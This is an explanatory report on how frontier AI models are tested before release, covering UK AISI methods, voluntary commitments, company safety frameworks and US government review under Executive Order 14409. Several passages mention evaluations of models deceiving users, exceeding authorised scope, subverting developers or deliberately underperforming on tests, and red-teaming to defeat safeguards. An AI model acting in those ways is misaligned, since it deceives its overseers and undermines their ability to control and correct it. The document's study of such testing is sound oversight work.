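# What counts as adequate pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

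## What pre-deployment testing is and what its founding texts leave open

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for serious risks before its developer releases it. The practice concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Testers check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and some also look for signs that it acts against the wishes of the people running it. Since 2023, most leading developers and some governments have publicly accepted that this testing should happen, but they disagree about how much is enough.

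OpenAI and its critics, for example, judged the same testing agreements against different promises. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models from the inside, and said the agreements fulfilled commitments it had made under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and allowed that the agreements might well satisfy the accord. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access, and the agreements offer only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

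### How a test runs

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the procedure in some detail. It comes from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests models from the major companies, often before release.

Because a release may be imminent, the evaluator's staff write the tasks, fix the scoring rules and draft the structure of the final report before they receive the model, and reviewers approve all of this before testing begins. The developer then gives them access to a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model at one point in its training. A copy on outside hardware could leak, so the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of possible safety practices, favours access through an interface unless the evaluator's security is good enough. The version tested may also differ from the one later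 released to the public. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though it has not settled how close the resemblance must be.

Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model's first answers may fall short of what a determined user could get from it, so testers rewrite their prompts, adjust settings that control how varied the output is, train the model further on the kind of task being tested, and look for ways around its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools such as internet access and lets it work through a problem in many steps. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they score, because otherwise the score would overstate the model's ability. UK AISI concedes that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim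 to draw out everything a model can do.

The tests vary in how much time and labour they take. Question sets take the least. A second language model grades the answers, using marking schemes that experts wrote and calibrated against human scores. For hacking ability, UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, which the model passes if it finds a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Red-teaming takes more labour, since specialists spend time with the model trying to obtain dangerous help or to defeat its safeguards as an adversary would. Uplift studies are the slowest. They compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine.

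UK AISI arranges these tests in tiers, and a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, with an uplift study where needed, can take several weeks. The institute says it is still working towards this system, and it does not know how often full red-teaming would confirm a reassuring result from the automated tests.

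Most of these are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving its users or exceeding the scope it was authorised to work in. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has an alignment task. According to Mowshowitz, it will examine, among other claims, whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert the company's intentions and whether they have tried to do so during internal use.

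Testers interpret a score by comparing it with the scores of people or earlier models. They report to the developer, who decides whether to release the model, hold it back or strengthen its safeguards first. UK AISI does not treat a good result as certification that a system is safe, because it judges the science too young to give confident assurance of that. Adequate testing therefore has to be defined by how the testers worked and what they were allowed to see, rather than simply by whether the model passed.

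### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the pre-deployment testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. They have the model from the beginning and can correct faults during training.

The UK launched its institute as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. In *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, the law firm Bird & Bird listed its founding functions as testing advanced systems, carrying out basic safety research and passing information between countries. The UK government gave it £100 million of initial funding. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had their own institutes, and the American one has since become the Center for AI Standards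 and Innovation (CAISI). The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began to set up joint tests.

Outside government there are a few small organisations, mostly non-profits. The best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. The four that OpenAI engaged were these three and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described a field that had been obscure two months earlier, and in which it was still unsettled who should pay these organisations, how much access they should have and whom they should report to.

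### What companies and governments promised

Seven American companies made the first public promises on pre-deployment testing in July 2023, when they accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", drawing on independent experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They agreed to give significant attention in this testing to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. They would also publish reports that included their safety evaluations and covered dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

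The numbered commitment on red-teaming does not put testing before release, although the introduction to the commitments does, as does a fact sheet quoted at the time by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The numbered commitment also sets no minimum length for testing and does not specify which version of the model outsiders should see. The list of subjects covers things a model might be able to do and harms it might cause in society, but not whether a model deceives its own developer. Because the duty applies to public releases, it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

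The scope was also narrow. The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed its rivals could release its best model yet without any obligation under them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed in September, instead compared a model with the company's own most advanced one. This closed the gap for the new signatories.

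At Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They stated that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, "including through systems for safety testing", and named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They left others to decide what the testing should involve, and encouraged only "context-appropriate transparency".

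The next day, a smaller group, without China but with ten AI companies and company divisions, went further. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", and governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". The UK government presented this as a move away from companies alone determining whether their models were safe, but the wording allows a government to see that an evaluation happens without running it, choosing the evaluator or having any power over the result. The passage on what to test refers to "potentially harmful capabilities" but not to alignment, which had been a concern in the previous day's declaration. Governments planned to share results with one another where they could do so safely, but did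 not promise to publish them.

Sixteen companies signed the third undertaking at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. It is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because the companies undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system".

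The signatories kept discretion over how they conduct the tests. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the commitments, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, home governments' role in setting thresholds, and the sharing of confidential detail with those governments. Signatories affirmed external red-teaming as current best practice, but they also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk. They defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so a company could take the word to include use by its own staff or to mean only release to customers.

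### Five open terms and the question of who decides

The people drafting the texts already knew about these gaps. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government discussed most of them in *Emerging Processes*, while noting that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". The summit texts adopted the general idea of testing but left out the details in *Emerging Processes*. The dispute over adequate testing is now about five of those details.

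One open question is how much time external evaluators need. The catalogue says developers should give them "sufficient time", which may have to increase as models become riskier or harder to assess, but it gives no figure. An evaluator with three days can run automated tests but would not have time for several of the methods that UK AISI relies on for firm conclusions.

Access matters just as much, because a tester who can test only the finished product is partly testing its safeguards, which are the trained refusals, request-blocking classifiers and account controls that stop harmful use. If the model refuses to discuss a pathogen, the tester learns little about the model's capabilities. The UK government therefore recommended giving evaluators access to versions without safety mitigations, known as pre-mitigation access, since users may find a way past the safeguards and someone who steals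 the model could remove them. UK AISI later asked for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, alongside the version meant for release.

The texts also differ on what to test for. The catalogue recommends evaluating models for "controllability issues", meaning a tendency to use their abilities in ways that neither users nor developers want, and a footnote gives "alignment" as another name for this. A company could test thoroughly for weapons and hacking risks and meet its commitments under the White House text without ever testing for controllability.

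Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, makes it unclear when "pre-deployment" ends. The UK government treated internal use as a small-scale form of deployment and observed that a high-risk system could do harm at that stage. By that definition, a test just before public release may come too late, because staff could already have been using the model for some time.

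The last of the five is publication. Developers commonly release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. The Seoul text lets the company leave out information if it judges that disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The catalogue would let evaluators share and discuss their own results, within limits, separately from the developer's report.

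Someone also has to decide what the words mean in a given case. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported on the first day that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the US government reviews frontier models under a framework it finalised in August 2026 but had still not published the following month, so outsiders could not tell what standard it applied. Altman called the review of his company's GPT-6 Astra model "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Governments also compete to test models first. The White House has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials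 have tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

People have answered these questions with four views of adequate testing. The first is that each developer should set its own tests in a published safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The second gives the central role to government testing of national security risks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 takes this approach, asking companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models before release. The third is that the law should set minimum conditions that every developer must meet. The European Union has begun to do this with its AI Act, and developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The fourth is that testing is adequate only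 when independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access to internal systems and staff.

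## The case for letting each developer set its own tests

Companies that favour setting their own tests still use outside testers, but they want to decide when to bring them in. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company turns to third parties if it judges that a release needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, gives many of the reasons for leaving such choices to the developer. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report describes its members' practices and does not argue against regulation.

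### How a safety framework works

The evaluator METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's framework is among the more detailed on procedure.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track. A risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risk must also be measurable, go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. The three kinds of capability that qualified in the 2025 version of its framework were helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

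Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

Before a release, staff decide what score on automated tests would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, then run the tests. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

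A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, so the company writes a further report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how well those measures work. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them. The committee recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a designee then decides.

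Not every framework has all these parts. METR found that all twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full ability when testing it. This last gap matters because a company that tests weakly may never find out that its model has crossed a threshold.

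### Why developers want to choose the tests

Developers know things about a model that outsiders do not, such as what they changed in training and how much computing power they used. The Forum describes research and testing teams working together to identify the training runs most likely to produce a jump in ability, and some developers track a model's scores during training. This lets them prepare safeguards early, which an evaluator who receives a checkpoint shortly before release cannot do.

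Developers can also act on a result quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, reported on tests from the previous few days of Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. A government would have struggled to reach and publish such a finding in that time, though the public had to rely on OpenAI to disclose it.

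Another argument is that test methods go out of date. Benchmarks lose their value once every strong model scores near the top, and the Forum calls its own account a snapshot. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by running the capability tests again on the safeguarded model. In 2025 it dropped this approach as "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. If a regulator had required the old method, companies would have had to keep using it until the rule changed. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests, but a weaker one against minimum terms of access for evaluators, since those do not depend on any one benchmark.

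Companies also want to match the effort to the risk that a release adds. The Forum describes three levels of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already assessed. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model can supply a skill whose absence now holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.
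- A threat simulation is a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, often run as an uplift study.

Threat simulations are so expensive that the Forum doubts they would be feasible, or even informative, for every model. A company that ran one for each small improvement would have fewer specialists free to test the models most likely to be dangerous.

Security is another reason to limit access. Every additional person or system that can reach an unreleased model gives a thief another way in. OpenAI restricts each employee's access to what their job requires, particularly for models at High, and reserves the right to redact published results to protect intellectual property or safety. But the security argument mainly concerns how outsiders test, since they can use an interface without holding a copy of the model.

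Finally, delaying a model also delays its benefits. A model that can find software flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and one that understands biology may help people find cures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, acknowledged that the company's newer safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI accepted them anyway, and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its own standards. Supporters of company discretion can fairly cite this as an example of a developer restraining itself without an outside order.

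### What triggers a test and who signs off

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release. It also includes AI agents for internal use only, if they are a substantial advance, and significant changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release.

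OpenAI's chief executive has final authority. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic used to tie each release more directly to its capability thresholds. The 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below them. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in place and assess the model again. The current policy makes Risk Reports central. In them, Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is acceptably low. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models, including unreleased ones, and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force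 since 8 July, has rules for choosing external reviewers of these reports and for the access they receive.

Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in at least one aspect of sign-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve companies, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive role similar to a dedicated risk officer.

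In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR surveyed, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It calls these Critical Capability Levels, and has them for misuse, AI research and misalignment. OpenAI, by contrast, lists a model's ability to undermine its safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests as a subject for research, outside the categories it formally tracks. METR counts Google among the nine companies that state when or how often they evaluate their models, and among the twelve that provide for some oversight of their policies.

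The Forum reports that most developers separate the staff who test models from those who build them, and that some also separate the testers from the people who decide on release. It wants decision-makers to have the authority to balance competing priorities. That authority makes them accountable, but the person accepting the risk may also be the one who most wants the launch. The company can also reorganise its testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

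### When a label decides whether testing is owed

If the duty to test depends on the type of release, the company's description of a release can determine whether it must be tested. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but it counts an "incremental update" as covered only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Similarly, when OpenAI fine-tunes an earlier model, or distils it by training a smaller model to imitate it, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures if the earlier one was below the "High" capability threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain.

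A company may have to test an update to find out whether it is minor. Quick automated screening helps, but small gains also add up. If a developer releases ten updates and compares each only with the one before, the tenth model could be well past a threshold even if no single step looked significant. The developer can avoid this by comparing every update with the last fully assessed model. The Forum's relative assessments use a previously evaluated model as the reference, although the developer chooses which one.

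According to the Forum, developers deciding which training runs deserve attention also consider whether the result will be "a major launch" in their most capable product series. They typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. The Forum makes an exception for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a model can be weak in general and still dangerous in one field.

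If early results indicate minimal risk, the Forum allows limited deployment while testing continues. Its examples, such as access for trusted partners and strict limits on use, keep the number of potential attackers small. A company that offered a "preview" to millions of people would lose that protection. OpenAI's framework contains no exemption for previews, but the company promises to publish test results only for "major deployments", so calling a release a preview could still reduce what it has to publish.

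### How much the published frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, tried to measure how much these documents commit companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They then scored twelve frameworks on every criterion, giving reasoning and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

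They also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind those scores would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

None of the twelve companies scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the usual categories, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their commitments.

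The low totals are open to challenge. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos is also an author of the study, so the same group helped write the standard and apply it. Other industries have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored companies on written commitments, which may not match what a company does. The peer ceiling is harder for companies to dismiss, because at least one competitor has already committed to each practice it includes.

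The study also supports one part of the developers' case more than another. Even the best practices in risk analysis reach only 39%, which fits the claim that the science is immature and methods need room to change. But the largest gap between the median and the ceiling is in governance, where companies can appoint a risk officer or bring in auditors without a new science of evaluation, and can copy arrangements from other industries.

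Some companies also base their safeguards partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework permits it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could allow standards to fall across the industry. OpenAI's conditions would slow that decline, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

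### The power to rewrite the standard

The main objection to this approach is that a company can change an inconvenient standard. Critics point to Anthropic, which replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy positions, accused it of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

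In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said it had found both benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. It wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable, so it introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic had always been able to revise the earlier policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

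This argument has some merit. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it would not follow. GovAI welcomed the new documents but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting, and it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken, including delaying its Mythos model. Those steps are evidence of good intentions, but they do not replace a commitment that outsiders could have checked in advance.

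Under the new system, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological safeguards that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was specific and demanding, and outsiders can read what the company promised. But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

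The policy now also changes often. It reached version 3.4 less than five months after version 3.0, and the August Risk Report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Even small edits can change the policy's substance. A footnote change that Anthropic described as "minor" in May 2025 widened the class of insiders its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop.

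OpenAI has had the opposite problem, because its framework changed too slowly. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still rewriting it, and said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a text that dated largely from 2023 (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Free Press Journal). On 1 September, *Path to Astra* rated OpenAI's Astra model Critical for hacking and linked to the 2025 framework. The revision was not an obvious retreat, since OpenAI was also tightening its monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

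Banning revisions would be a mistake, since some changes correct errors or add protection. Stelling and colleagues make the more modest proposal that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic already attaches a changelog to its policy. A log lets outsiders see that a standard has weakened, but it gives them no power to stop it.

Law can set a minimum standard. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but manipulation reappears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document also defines severe harm much more broadly, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI still prefers to address manipulation by monitoring models after release, so the new framework widened the list of risks without adding much testing for this one. Amodei now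 wants legislation as well as company policy, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI laws alongside the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

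## The case for government testing of national security risks

A developer that writes its own tests can weaken them later, and on some subjects it also lacks the information to write good ones. A company testing whether its model could help someone attack a power grid does not know which weaknesses in the grid foreign spies have already found, but a government may. Supporters of state testing therefore hold that a model has been adequately tested only if the government has checked it for a short list of dangerous capabilities, mainly cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons. They would leave most other testing to developers.

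Classified knowledge helps testers choose realistic tasks and judge the results. A hacking test is more informative if the people who write it know how hostile states break into networks today. In weapons tests, a realistic question can itself teach the reader something dangerous, and a government already has cleared staff and secure buildings for such material. Federal agencies can also act on a bad result. If a model finds flaws in the software that hospitals use, officials can organise repairs before attackers get a similar model.

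Government security review of technology has precedents. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the present American system but accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, compares the American approach to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods such as sensors and lasers.

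The argument is weaker for risks outside the short list. For example, a spy agency has no special insight into whether a model deceives its own developer, and the developer's staff probably understand that problem better.

### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The United States now has two overlapping systems of government testing. The older one is civilian. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with individual companies.

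The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to research AI capabilities and security. Developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

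Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with the government in August 2024 that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. The May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of companies to five. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Chris Fall, CAISI's newly appointed director, said the expanded agreements would help it scale up its work "at a critical moment".

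CAISI says it has conducted more than 40 evaluations. This suggests its staff have had plenty of practice, although outsiders cannot tell from the number alone how thorough each evaluation was or whether any developer changed a model because of it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump created the newer system with an order on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and gave the leading role to an intelligence agency. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traced the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability.

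Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define that term. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department is consulted on the system's design but is not on this list, so the department's CAISI has no named part in deciding which models qualify.

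Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company and the government then together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. In a separate provision, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures are meant to give defenders a head start as well as to find out what a model can do.

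Trump's executive order calls for government access to frontier AI models for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release them "to other trusted partners". Many reports misstate this timing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, counted the 30 days back from public release.

Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Federal testers could have it from 1 to 30 September. Under JURIST's version, they would be testing it in October, when the banks already had it. The order does not require a trusted-partner stage or set its length. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer testers only a week and still comply.

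Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government can therefore test a model under this order but cannot use the order to block its release if the results are bad.

### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House seemed ready to sign that draft in late May and had already invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The signed order has a shorter period, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14 days, and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

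The most likely reason for dropping the draft is worry about competition with China. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) attributes this explanation to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The account is second-hand, but it fits the industry's complaints about delay.

The 90-day period also drew a practical objection. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle and said that shortening it was probably good, especially for a voluntary system. Few companies would volunteer for a review that might outlast their lead over competitors. Thirty days is still long enough for several weeks of red-teaming, if a company grants the whole period and the testers have prepared.

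### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the framework the next day to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

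The government has kept the framework's text private, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that a covered model must be closed (its developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Various officials, rather than a single office, share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own, in which case the review would also restrict internal use for up to a month.

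Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. This reduces the risk that the released model differs from the one the government tested. But it leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems, and a company with a launch date and waiting customers will be reluctant to retrain.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot recall it, so a check before release is especially valuable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. The framework therefore misses many of the models that most worry Washington. Including open models would cover American companies that publish their weights, though Chinese developers would still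 be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told industry they were considering this change.

Little is public about how the government has used the framework since, including in its review of OpenAI's Astra. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covers. He also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which is a relevant question because the White House reportedly asked two companies to make UK AISI wait.

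### A benchmark for hacking alone

The most obvious gap is that the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also described the tests in the finished framework as cybersecurity assessments. The benchmark would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but could give dangerous help with a pathogen. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, which judged the framework from leaks to the press, found that it did not seem to address many core safety concerns.

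Supporters can answer that hacking is where the NSA has the most to contribute, and where models have recently caused the most alarm. The order also leaves in place CAISI's agreements, which are not limited to models above the NSA's threshold. In October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to report to him. Its focuses include biosecurity, and its report is to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

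That is a reasonable defence of starting with cyber attack, but present coverage still falls short of the standard set by supporters of government testing themselves. The task force can only make recommendations. CAISI's agreements cover five companies, and if testing under one of them produced a worrying biological result, the model would not become a covered frontier model, because the order bases that designation on hacking ability.

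### Secret criteria

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the regulated companies may read. Nolan quoted its statement that if only tech companies know the rules, "it doesn't work". Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint, because they have to guess at rules that competitors have read and can plan releases around. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

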